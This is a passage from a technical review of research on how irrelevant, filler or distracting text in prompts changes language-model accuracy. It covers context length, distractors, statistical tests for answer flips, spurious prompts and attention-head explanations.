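A language model represents the order of the text by giving each token a position number. Masking stops the model from attending to the filler, but the filler tokens still take up position numbers. If the evidence ends at position 100 and about 30,000 masked tokens follow, the question starts at about position 30,100, with nothing visible in between. Du and colleagues treat this gap as added length without distraction, but it may instead be a kind of input that was absent from the model's training.

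Liu tested this in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (November 2026). Liu first reproduced the accuracy loss with masked filler. On 1,000 MMLU questions, 30,000 masked tokens lowered accuracy by 11 to 18 points for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Liu then compared masked and visible filler on a simpler task, in which the model must recall a code given earlier in the prompt, in a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821."

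With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler left visible, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the right code 96% to 99% of the time. With the same filler masked, it found the code only 48% to 54% of the time. If masking only removed distraction, the masked version should have been at least as easy, so these results weaken the premise that masked filler does not disturb the model in some other way. There is a hint of the same problem in Du and colleagues' results, where masked filler hurt Llama more than visible spaces did on all four tasks.

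Spaces may not be harmless either. Liu also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU with about 4,000 tokens of different fillers.

| Filler | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Spaces | 36.0% |

Adding spaces lowered the score by 23 points, while adding neutral text lowered it by less than two, although the prompts were equally long. For this model, length can't explain most of the drop from spaces. The spaces didn't cause this drop at about 2,000 tokens, so it seems to take more of them.

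### Can both studies be right?

The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because Liu's task only requires the model to find a number and copy it, while Du's tasks also require it to calculate, write code or answer exam questions. Length could make a model slightly worse at everything and still leave it able to copy four digits. Liu accepts that length may affect reasoning and limits the main claim to retrieval (finding a fact in the prompt).

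Masking explains some of the disagreement, but it can't explain the losses with essays, which were visible and left no gap. Llama lost 21.4 points on MMLU with only 7,500 tokens of essays. An essay by the investor Paul Graham is unlikely to contain many plausible answers to an exam question, so this loss may be the best evidence for a length effect in Du's study, even though essays are the least tightly controlled filler. An experiment with neutral, visible prose on MMLU at 30,000 tokens is still missing. Liu's comparison of visible and masked filler on MMLU stops at about 4,000.

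Liu's evidence about competition is also hard to interpret. Replacing the neutral filler with statements in the same form as the evidence lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy to between 11% and 21% in prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. But the new filler used only 51 different nouns, so some of its statements gave another code for the river named in the evidence. A competent solver with two codes for the river and no reason to prefer either could only guess.

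These contradictions caused most of the drop in accuracy. In prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models Liu tested were right 97% to 100% of the time when there was no rival code, and 25% to 52% when there was at least one. Statements about other nouns barely lowered accuracy, although most of the prompts without a rival code were very short. Every prompt of 4,000 tokens or more contained a rival code, so the experiment doesn't show how much related but consistent text lowers accuracy in a long prompt.

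### The same length with different content

*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) avoided most of this problem by using related passages that did not contain the answer. It placed one useful passage among three kinds of filler: a few short sentences about grass and sky, repeated; random Wikipedia passages; or passages that a search engine found for the question. This table shows accuracy on Natural Questions at about 4,000 and 128,000 tokens.

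| Model | Repeated sentences | Random passages | Related passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 76.0% → 55.5% | 75.0% → 30.5% | 57.5% → 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.5% → 68.0% | 78.5% → 44.5% | 74.0% → 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0% → 87.0% | 88.5% → 82.5% | 82.5% → 62.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93.0% → 91.5% | 94.0% → 91.5% | 88.0% → 77.5% |

Each score is based on 200 questions, so a difference of two or three points could be due to chance. The repeated sentences lowered the two smaller models' scores by 16 to 20 points, which suggests that length can reduce scores even when the filler is visible and has almost no content. The same extra length barely changed the other two models' scores. Related passages lowered every model's score by more than 10 points as the prompt grew.

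A small share of related text caused much of the loss in accuracy. In 128,000-token prompts, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 68.0% to 45.5% when related passages replaced 10% of the repeated sentences, and to 32.5% when they replaced all of them. Gao and colleagues compare this to the first drop of ink in a glass of water, though 10% of such a prompt is still roughly a hundred passages.

They explain the pattern by how models divide their attention. If s is the model's score for how well the evidence matches what it is looking for, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores for the other tokens, the evidence receives

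attention share = e^s ÷ (e^s + e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …).

Because attention scores are used as exponents, a few close matches can receive more attention than thousands of poor ones. In the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that look up information, a token from a related passage received about 340 times as much attention as a token from the repeated sentences. If related text made up 10% of the filler, it would therefore receive about 97% of the attention given to the filler.

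Liu's measurements fit this account. The attention left on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the filler lowered the score, while length explained 2% to 8%. But prompt length varied only fourfold in that comparison, which limited how much it could explain. Liu also did not change the attention directly, so the link between attention and the score may not be causal.

Length still mattered in another of Gao and colleagues' experiments, which used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They started with prompts of 131,000 tokens, 20% of them from related passages, and removed only random passages. Accuracy rose as the prompts shrank, even though about 26,000 tokens of related text remained. They also removed only related passages from a second set of prompts, which began with 80% related text. The gains were nearly the same until the prompts were down to 47,000 tokens. Below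 that, removing the last related passages helped more.

So removing unrelated passages can raise scores even when the related ones remain. This supports the premise that longer prompts lower scores, but it doesn't prove that length alone is the cause, because random passages may also compete for attention.

A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) gave two small models one useful excerpt and 19 related ones, each about 50 words long. They then replaced 15 of the related excerpts with less related ones from the same collection.

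| Model | Useful excerpt only | With 19 related excerpts | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5% | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 22.0% | 26.5% |

The swap recovered about a fifth of Phi-2's loss in exact-match score and less of Qwen's, and Qwen's gain could be chance. A more lenient measure, whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the response, rose more clearly, by 7 points for Phi-2 and 9 for Qwen. Content therefore affects scores even when length is the same. Length could explain the remaining loss, but so could the four related excerpts still in the prompt, since Gao's results suggest that a few can cause much of the harm. With 80-word excerpts, Qwen's exact-match score did not improve.

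### Context rot

People often call the decline in performance on long inputs "context rot", after Chroma's July 2025 report *Context Rot*. Chroma, which works on search tools for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most of the experiments, Chroma hid one sentence in a long text and asked the models about it.

All the models became less reliable as the text grew, and they declined faster when the hidden sentence and the question were less similar in meaning. The models could usually handle these less similar pairs in short texts, so the pairs alone were not too hard. Chroma concludes that length caused the decline. But the researchers had written the hidden sentences to match a common topic in one of the surrounding texts, so in some of the tests a longer text also contained more related material. The result is much better evidence that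 scores fall with length than that the filler does not distract the models.

Chroma then added distractors. In the hidden sentence, the best writing tip from a college classmate was to write every week, and one distractor attributed a different tip to a college professor. A single distractor lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the text got longer. Some distractors reduced performance more than others.

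The models also did better when Chroma shuffled the filler's sentences into random order, although its length and topic stayed the same. Chroma doesn't know why, but length can't explain the difference.

The report's most realistic comparison used 306 questions about past conversations. Every model did better with about 300 tokens of relevant conversation than with the full history of about 113,000 tokens. This shows what a user might gain from a shorter prompt, but it does little to identify the cause, because the full history was longer, contained distractors and required the model to search. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 also tended to say they could not find the answer when unsure, which lowered their scores.

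### More text or more work?

Long tasks often contain more items to process, so a drop in score caused by the number of items can look like an effect of length. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave 16 models up to 2,000 short items at once and asked for a total, such as the number of positive film reviews. The models could handle every item correctly on its own, but their success rates declined gradually at first and fell below 20% at 2,000 items.

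To separate the effect of the number of items from that of length, Chen and colleagues added sentences about grass and sky to each item. The average item grew from about 136 tokens to 326, but success rates barely changed. A hundred items with filler were about as long as 240 without it, but about as easy as a hundred ordinary ones. Success also correlated more strongly with the number of items (−0.61) than with total length (−0.37). When the number of items stayed the same, length had no clear relationship with success.

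These results weaken the idea that irrelevant text lowers scores by making prompts longer, at least for counting and adding. But the filler was unusually easy to ignore because a label marked where it started and ended. Chen and colleagues also excluded the most expensive models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from this part of the study to save money.

### How far the results carry to larger models

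Most of the evidence for a large length effect, and most of Liu's evidence against it, comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Du and colleagues also tested three larger commercial models with spaces as filler, and most of the losses were much smaller. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still scored 100% on VarSum. GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MMLU, while Gemini gained 6.2 on GSM8K and lost 3.9 on MMLU.

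The Claude results are hard to trust. The text and the table name different versions of the model, and the VarSum and HumanEval rows are identical, which suggests a copying error. Claude's MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the drop probably came from unusable answers rather than bad reasoning.

Arjmandi tested more recent models in an August 2026 study. This table shows their BABILong scores before and after removing irrelevant text that made up as much as 75% of each prompt.

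| Model | Full prompt | Shortened prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 95.0% |

The gains for Haiku and Sonnet are statistically significant, but those for Opus and GPT-5.5 are not. Arjmandi says Opus and GPT-5.5 had already reached their ceiling, but Opus still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. A better explanation is that the irrelevant text did not cause most of its errors. The low scores for Haiku and Sonnet may partly reflect the grading, which required an exact answer on the first line of the response.

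The averages somewhat understate the effect of filler, because a quarter of the questions had none to remove. The typical BABILong prompt was only about 7,000 tokens long. GraphWalks, which tests whether models can follow links in a network, used prompts of about 68,000 tokens. Removing irrelevant links from those prompts made no significant difference for any of the four models.

For large models, neutral filler seems to lower scores only slightly when the task is to find a fact, but related text lowered Qwen3-Next-80B's score by more than 10 points as the prompt grew. On multi-hop questions, that model's score fell 16 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens even when the added text was random passages, but it did not fall with the repeated sentences. None of these studies gave the frontier models of late 2026 a reasoning task with long, visible, neutral prose, so it is still unknown whether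 long neutral filler harms their reasoning.

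## Gains, losses and stable averages

A score shift is an average over many questions, so gains on some can cancel losses on others. After irrelevant text is added to its prompt, a model can get different questions right and still have the same score. A change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, is called a flip. Counting flips shows how many questions were affected, including those whose changes cancel out in the average, and makes small shifts in the average easier to detect.

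### A two-point drop

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions twice, once on their own and once after some irrelevant text.

| | Right with the text | Wrong with the text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the text | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Wrong without the text | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The score falls from 80% to 78%, a net loss of 20 questions, but 100 questions flipped.

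Whether the drop could be chance depends on how the evaluator compares the two runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for two methods. An evaluator who treats the runs as independent gets a standard error of

√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 1,000 + 0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 1,000) = 1.8 points.

The drop is then about 1.1 standard errors (z ≈ 1.1), well short of the 1.96 that usually counts as significant. But both runs used the same questions, so the evaluator can instead take the difference for each question. This is −1 for the 60 losses, +1 for the 40 gains and 0 for the other 900. The standard error of the average difference is

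√((0.10 − 0.02²) ÷ 1,000) = 1.0 point,

and z is about 2.0. Pairing helps because a score depends partly on how hard the benchmark's questions happen to be, and that uncertainty mostly cancels when both runs use the same ones. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), paired comparison can detect differences several times smaller.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes McNemar's test as the standard one for paired results of this kind. It uses only the flips. With b losses and c gains,

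χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (60 − 40)² ÷ 100 = 4.0,

which gives a p-value of about 0.046. If the text had no overall effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The formula approximates the chance of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40. An exact version, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B, calculates that chance directly and gives about 0.057.

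So the same data are significant at the usual 5% level on one version of the test but not on the other. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* favors the approximate version, or a compromise called the mid-p test, because the exact version misses more real differences. The mid-p value here is also about 0.046. A p-value of 0.046 is almost the same strength of evidence as 0.057, and neither is very strong.

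### How many questions are enough?

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed. With one answer per question in each condition, it comes to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v ÷ d²,

where v is the variance of the question-by-question differences and d is the smallest shift worth detecting. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size. If 10% of questions flip, v is about 0.10, and detecting a 3-point drop takes roughly 870 questions.

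Many studies in this field use fewer questions. At the same flip rate, a study using the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond can reliably detect only shifts of at least about 6 points. With the 56 questions that Chatziveroglou and colleagues used, the shift must be at least about 12 points.

Asking each question several times helps when answers vary from run to run. In Miller's example of a 198-question benchmark with much noisier answers, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

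A model that fails one version of a question is likely to fail others, so additional versions are less useful than new questions. Miller shows how to correct the standard error for groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one. GSM-IC's 4,000 altered problems came from only 100 originals, so they contain less information than 4,000 separate problems would.

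A more basic limitation of McNemar's test is that it detects only a net change. If the irrelevant text had turned 200 right answers wrong and 200 wrong answers right, χ² would be zero even though 400 answers had changed.

However, a large number of flips doesn't prove that the added text had any effect. If a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly, the results of two identical runs will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is one half when p is 0.5. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation but can make a tiny change in probability look like a complete reversal. On a true-or-false question, a model with a 51% chance of choosing the right answer will now always choose it, and if added text reduces that chance to 49%, the model will always be wrong. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

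### Separating instability from luck

Zhang and colleagues avoided both problems by asking each question many times at a temperature of 1. In their July 2026 study, eight models answered each question 20 times without added context and 20 times after one of ten 10,000-token contexts made of pseudo-words. The researchers used up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult academic questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). Each model therefore gave up to 20,000 answers per benchmark, and the researchers list the resources this requires as a problem for future work.

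If Δᵢ is the change in a model's success rate on question i, and there are N questions, then

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) ÷ N.

The score shift is the average change in score per question, and instability is the average size of those changes, ignoring their direction. If one of two questions improves by 30 points and the other worsens by 30, the score shift is zero and the instability is 30.

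Their second measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average loss on the tenth of questions that suffered most. With the changes sorted so that Δ₍₁₎ is the largest loss, and m equal to a tenth of N,

worst-tail degradation = −(Δ₍₁₎ + Δ₍₂₎ + … + Δ₍m₎) ÷ m.

Both measures would be above zero even if the text had no effect. If a model answers a question correctly half the time and gets 20 tries in each condition, its success rate will appear to change by about 12.5 points on average through luck alone. Picking the worst tenth then selects the questions with the worst luck.

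The noise floor is the apparent change that luck alone produces. To estimate it, Zhang and colleagues used only the answers given without added text. In each of 1,000 simulations, they drew from these answers to create a fake baseline and ten fake contexts, then calculated both measures as if the contexts were real. They subtracted the average results from the observed values. For example, Mistral Large 3 lost 65.3 points on its worst tenth of GPQA, and subtracting the noise floor of 12.1 gives a corrected loss of 53.2.

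### What the averages hid

The table shows changes in percentage points for two of the benchmarks. The figures for instability and for the loss on the worst tenth already have the noise floor subtracted.

| Model | MMLU-Pro: average change | Instability | Loss on worst tenth | GPQA: average change | Instability | Loss on worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
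| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

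The first six models answered without a separate reasoning stage, and the last two used the lowest reasoning setting available. Many people use such models with more reasoning, which affects the results.

GPT-5.5 was the most stable model. Its average moved by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, and it never lost more than 12.2 points on its worst tenth of questions. GPT-4.1's average on MMLU-Pro was misleading, because it did not change to one decimal place although the model lost nearly 20 points on its worst tenth of questions. Its instability was 4.3, so with no change in the average, gains and losses each contributed a little over 2 points.

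Some averages changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA from text that contained no information. Before the noise correction, Gemini's gains added about 12.5 points to its average and its losses subtracted 4. An evaluator who saw only the higher score would not know that Gemini had become much less reliable on some questions.

Some of the changes were on very easy questions. GPT-5.4 had to compute 22 ÷ 2 + 9. Without the pseudo-words, it first wrote 19 but corrected itself and chose 20. With them, it added 11 and 9 and got 19. On another question, it had to say which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry. The options included Z, which is not a vowel, and GPT-5.4 chose it when nothing came before the question. After 10,000 tokens of gibberish, it correctly chose E.

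The 53.2-point loss for Mistral Large 3 is somewhat uncertain because the worst tenth is only 19 questions. Zhang and colleagues used 190 GPQA questions after removing a few that might trigger the companies' abuse filters. The 95% interval for the uncorrected loss runs from 49 to 79 points.

But the correction probably subtracts too much. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, the corrected instability of 1.2 is smaller than the average drop of 2.1. This can't be true of the real values, because an average of absolute changes can never be smaller than the size of the average change. A second method also suggests that the correction is too large. It used half of the answers to find the worst tenth of questions and the other half to measure the loss on them, so that bad luck in the first half would not affect the measured loss. This gave a larger loss than the noise-floor method in 31 of 32 cases, including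 61.7 points for Mistral on GPQA and 15.6 for GPT-5.5.

Low instability is also less impressive when a model gets almost everything wrong. GPT-4.1 had an instability of only 1.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, but it initially answered just 3.8% of the questions correctly, so few of its answers could change from right to wrong.

### Different models, different questions

Zhang and colleagues found almost no tendency for the same questions to flip for every model, so benchmark designers would struggle to find a set of questions to remove. On both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, the correlation between two models' question-by-question changes averaged 0.00, where 1 would be a perfect match. On MMLU-Pro, the overlap between two models' worst tenths of questions works out at about 8 out of 50, compared with about 5 by chance.

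Noisy measurements can hide a real correlation, so the researchers checked how consistently they could measure each model's changes. They split each model's answers into random halves and measured the change on every question once in each half. The correlation between the halves averaged 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. At that level of noise, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have shown up as at least 0.22. The result is less certain for Humanity's Last Exam, where the correlation between the halves was only 0.50.

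Within a single model, some questions do seem fragile. GPT-5.4 also answered questions after random tokens, random web pages and a conversation about 20 other questions from the same benchmark. The changes from different kinds of text had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. The conversation caused the most instability on both benchmarks. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the researchers could read each answer's probability directly, without sampling noise, and the correlation between kinds of text was 0.70.

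GPT-5.4's success rate tended to change more on questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, but the correlation was modest (0.21), and this uncertainty did not predict whether the change would be a gain or a loss. Three models also judged whether each question was ambiguous or lacked necessary information, and their verdicts had no relationship with how much GPT-5.4's success rate changed.

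### Ten tokens, and more reasoning

As few as ten tokens of pseudo-words caused measurable instability on MMLU-Pro, and longer text generally caused more. For GPT-5.4, the loss on the worst tenth kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while for GPT-5.5 it stopped growing after about 100.

The length of the added text also affected which questions' scores changed. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. An evaluator therefore can't use a short nonsense prefix to find the questions that a long document will affect.

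More reasoning reduced errors but did not eliminate them. When GPT-5.4 went from no reasoning to the low setting, both instability and the loss on its worst tenth fell sharply. Going from medium to high did not further reduce the loss on the worst tenth for either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. With high reasoning, GPT-5.4 made almost no new arithmetic mistakes, but it still sometimes misread the problem or applied the wrong rule.

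Part of the improvement may come from the model answering the questions better. GPT-5.4's ordinary MMLU-Pro score rose from 81.2% to 87.9% with low reasoning, which probably left fewer questions that it was about equally likely to get right or wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, to think step by step. Its loss on the worst tenth fell from 19.7 points to 6.4 on MMLU-Pro and from 22.7 to 3.7 on GPQA. On SimpleQA it fell less, from 11.8 to 7.6. That makes sense, because thinking step by step can catch an arithmetic mistake but is less likely to help a model remember who came second in a football group.

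### Unrelated instructions that raise the score

Webson and Pavlick (2022) found that relevant and irrelevant instructions led to similar performance, according to *Deconstructing In-Context Learning* (Shivagunde, Lialin and colleagues, 2024). Shivagunde and colleagues then tested ten older models on ten tasks. They added either real instructions or the same number of tokens of random words to prompts that contained four worked examples.

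| Model | Examples only | With real instructions | With random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 28.1 | 40.7 | 40.4 |
| OPT-30B | 38.3 | 45.6 | 40.5 |
| Vicuna-33B | 48.5 | 61.7 | 50.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.1 | 64.5 | 48.2 |

Random words helped the smallest model almost as much as real instructions did. The largest model gained 15 points from real instructions and nothing from random words. These models are now mainly of historical interest, but the results show that a gain from added text does not prove that a model understood it.

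Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for prompts unrelated to the task that score well. They had Qwen3.5-27B write 24 system prompts in styles such as a ritual, a classified memo or a lamp keeper's instructions. A filter rejected any prompt that used words connected with the task. The researchers tested the rest on training questions, kept the best five, and had Qwen write 24 variations on them. After three rounds of variations, they chose the winner on a second set of questions and measured its accuracy on a third.

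The table shows average accuracy across seven benchmarks. The second column shows the best of seven standard prompting methods, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning. PromptWizard is a program that searches for good prompts about the task itself.

| Model | Best standard method | PromptWizard | Best unrelated prompt found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
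| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

### What a search can prove

The best score among many prompts tends to be too high by chance, just as the worst score among twelve persona names tends to be too low. If 96 equally good prompts, each with a true success rate of 50%, were tested on 100 questions, the best would score about 62% by chance. Batorski and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the winning prompts on new questions, so luck during the search did not inflate the final scores.

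Their results therefore show that a search can find unrelated prompts with high scores. The researchers discarded nearly all of the candidates, so the results don't show that a typical unrelated prompt helps. An operator who adds a paragraph about lamp keepers to a system prompt should not expect a gain.

The successful prompts were also probably not wholly irrelevant. Every prompt had to include instructions to answer the question directly and to finish with an answer in a fixed format. Both instructions can raise a score by making the answer easier to extract, so the prompts were mixed context, as this report uses the term.

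Several results suggest that these instructions produced much of the effect. When Batorski and colleagues replaced nearly all the other text with gibberish, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% on GPQA, compared with 54.4% with the readable prompt, so the text about lamp keepers and rituals evidently contributed little there. The prompts also often failed on other benchmarks. OLMo-3-7B scored 89.7% on GSM8K with the prompt found for GSM8K, but 14.2% with the one found for MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test. A prompt that asks for an option letter would explain the low score, since GSM8K answers are numbers.

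The standard methods may have lost points for similar reasons. Qwen3.5-27B scored between 47% and 83% on GSM8K using those methods, while Verma's much smaller Qwen3-8B exceeded 90% once it had enough room to answer. The larger model was probably better at grade-school arithmetic than its scores indicate. Some of its answers likely ran out of space or came in a form that the grader missed, and the unrelated prompts likely reduced those failures.

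But other parts of a prompt can also raise scores. When the researchers built up a successful prompt for Qwen3.5-0.8B piece by piece on MuSR, a set of short mysteries, the format instruction alone scored close to chance. The score rose as they added a role, a tone of voice and a list of things the model must not do. This was one small model on one benchmark, and judging by the scores, the test set probably had only about 50 questions.

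Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts that would make models always choose the first option. With the best prompts they found, Qwen3.5-27B chose the first option on GPQA 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.2% when directly ordered to do so. However, the researchers had given the prompt generator hints such as "the initial path is the only path". Prompts based on such hints are disguised instructions, so a model that follows them is not responding to irrelevant text.

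### The "power of noise"

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) made a better-known claim in *The Power of Noise*, that adding random documents improved accuracy by up to 35% in systems that look up documents before answering. That figure is a relative increase. Llama 2 7B answered 18.7% of questions correctly with four search results in the prompt and 25.3% when 15 random Wikipedia passages were added, a gain of 6.6 percentage points.

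The researchers also ran a simpler test in which the prompt always included the passage with the answer. When that passage came immediately before the question, adding random documents raised the score of MPT 7B from 21.5% to 29.3% and that of Llama 2 from 56.4% to 58.6%. The score of a third model, Falcon 7B, fell. But Llama 2's score dropped to 31.1% when the passage with the answer came first and four random documents separated it from the question.

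The baselines are surprisingly low for a test in which the answer is in the prompt. The models were instructed to extract an answer of at most five tokens, or write "NO-RES" if the documents did not contain one. The harness cut off every response after 15 tokens. It also sent the prompt as plain text, without the formatting that chat models are trained on.

In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original gains and then changed these settings. They used each model's chat format, raised the token limit from five to 100, and removed the "NO-RES" option. The useful passage was always next to the question.

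| Model | Original settings, no random documents | Original settings, 14 random documents | Revised settings, no random documents | Revised settings, 14 random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.9% | 61.0% | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6% | 67.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 71.3% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6% | 52.3% | 87.1% | 86.8% |

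Llama 3's 53-point gain under the original settings is weaker evidence for the claim than its size suggests. Mazuryk and colleagues read its responses and found that 73.6% contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)". Nearly all of those responses were wrong. For unclear reasons, the random documents made Llama 3 less likely to produce the placeholder. With the revised settings, it scored 87.0% without any random documents.

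No single setting explains all the results. With the chat format and the 100-token limit but the old instructions, Llama 2 still gained 14 points with 14 random documents. Without random documents, about half of its wrong answers contained "NO-RES", although the answer was in the prompt. The gain disappeared when the researchers also changed the instructions. The wording of the new instructions still mattered a little. Another version asked for a short answer and let the model say it was unsure. With that version, adding 14 random documents raised Qwen2.5 from 76.1% to 78.4%, lowered Llama 2 from 77.3% to 72.3%, and lowered the other three models slightly.

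Scores are higher under the revised settings partly because a response counts as correct if it contains an accepted answer anywhere, and a 100-token response is more likely to contain one than a 15-token response. This doesn't affect the comparison between zero and 14 random documents under the same settings.

The original models also ran in a compressed form that stored each number in 4 bits. Mazuryk and colleagues concluded that this compression did not cause the effect. Their results are less clear for Llama 2, where adding 14 random documents raised the score by 2.2 points when the model was compressed but by only 0.1 at higher precision, as the table shows.

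The re-examination is convincing for prompts that contain the right passage. It is less conclusive about the headline 35% figure, which came from prompts built from real search results, where the answer is often missing. Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced the gains from search results under the original settings, but they tested the revised settings only on prompts that contained the right passage. The same problems with short limits and "NO-RES" could easily explain the search-result gains too, but no experiment has shown this yet.

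## Why irrelevant text changes answers

The harness caused some of the gains and losses in the last section, but the pseudo-words changed the models' answers themselves. Before choosing each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score (a logit) and converts the scores into probabilities. Raising one token's score by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. The earlier text affects these scores through components called attention heads. Each head divides its attention among the earlier tokens, so added text usually takes some attention away from the question.

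Researchers have proposed at least four more specific explanations. Each accounts for some of the errors.

### Words in the prompt become more likely

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (May 2025) described contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to give a higher score to any token that has already appeared in the prompt. They tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters on simple factual questions, such as what color mangoes are on the inside.

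| Kind of context | Example | Word that becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Related | "On the inside, bananas are white." | white |
| Related but false | "On the inside, bananas are green." | green |
| Unrelated | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Ottawa |
| Random word | "Promotion" | Promotion |

The word's score rose in every condition, and false statements had a stronger effect than true ones. These words typically started with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, and the context could multiply it by 10 to 100. A hundredfold increase from 0.001% is only 0.1%, so a random word will rarely become the answer. The effect matters more when the word was already a plausible answer. Entrainment should therefore make related distractors more harmful than unrelated ones, and wrong answers should often be copied from the added text, as Yoran and colleagues found with search results.

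Related text can also help. Llama 3.1 8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". Its top answers included "Spanish" when the prompt came after a sentence saying that Russia's main language is Russian. Niu and colleagues call such sentences distracting because they don't contain the answer. This sentence is relevant under this report's definition because it shows that the answer should be the name of a language.

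Switching off attention heads provides the best evidence that entrainment has a specific cause inside the model. Niu and colleagues used an automatic search to find 36 of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads that drove the effect on questions about capital cities. On new questions, the wrong capital mentioned in the context ranked about 38th on average among all possible next tokens. With the 36 heads off, it fell to about 1,290th, compared with 1,757th with no context, so these heads cause most of the increase. But the correct capital ranked first on average with or without the context, so on these questions entrainment made a wrong answer more likely without making the model choose it.

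Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested whether switching off attention heads also restores accuracy. They gave six models a true sentence, such as "Paris is part of France", and then a question about something else, such as which country Tokyo is in. They measured entrainment as the rise in the log probability of the model repeating the sentence, averaged over the sentence's tokens.

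| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Accuracy without the sentence | Accuracy with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random heads | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| Heads involved in many kinds of question (2–4% of all heads) | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |
| Heads chosen for each kind of question | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |

Switching off random heads, as a control, left entrainment unchanged and lowered accuracy slightly. The benefit in the third row therefore comes from switching off the particular heads chosen there, which means entrainment causes some wrong answers.

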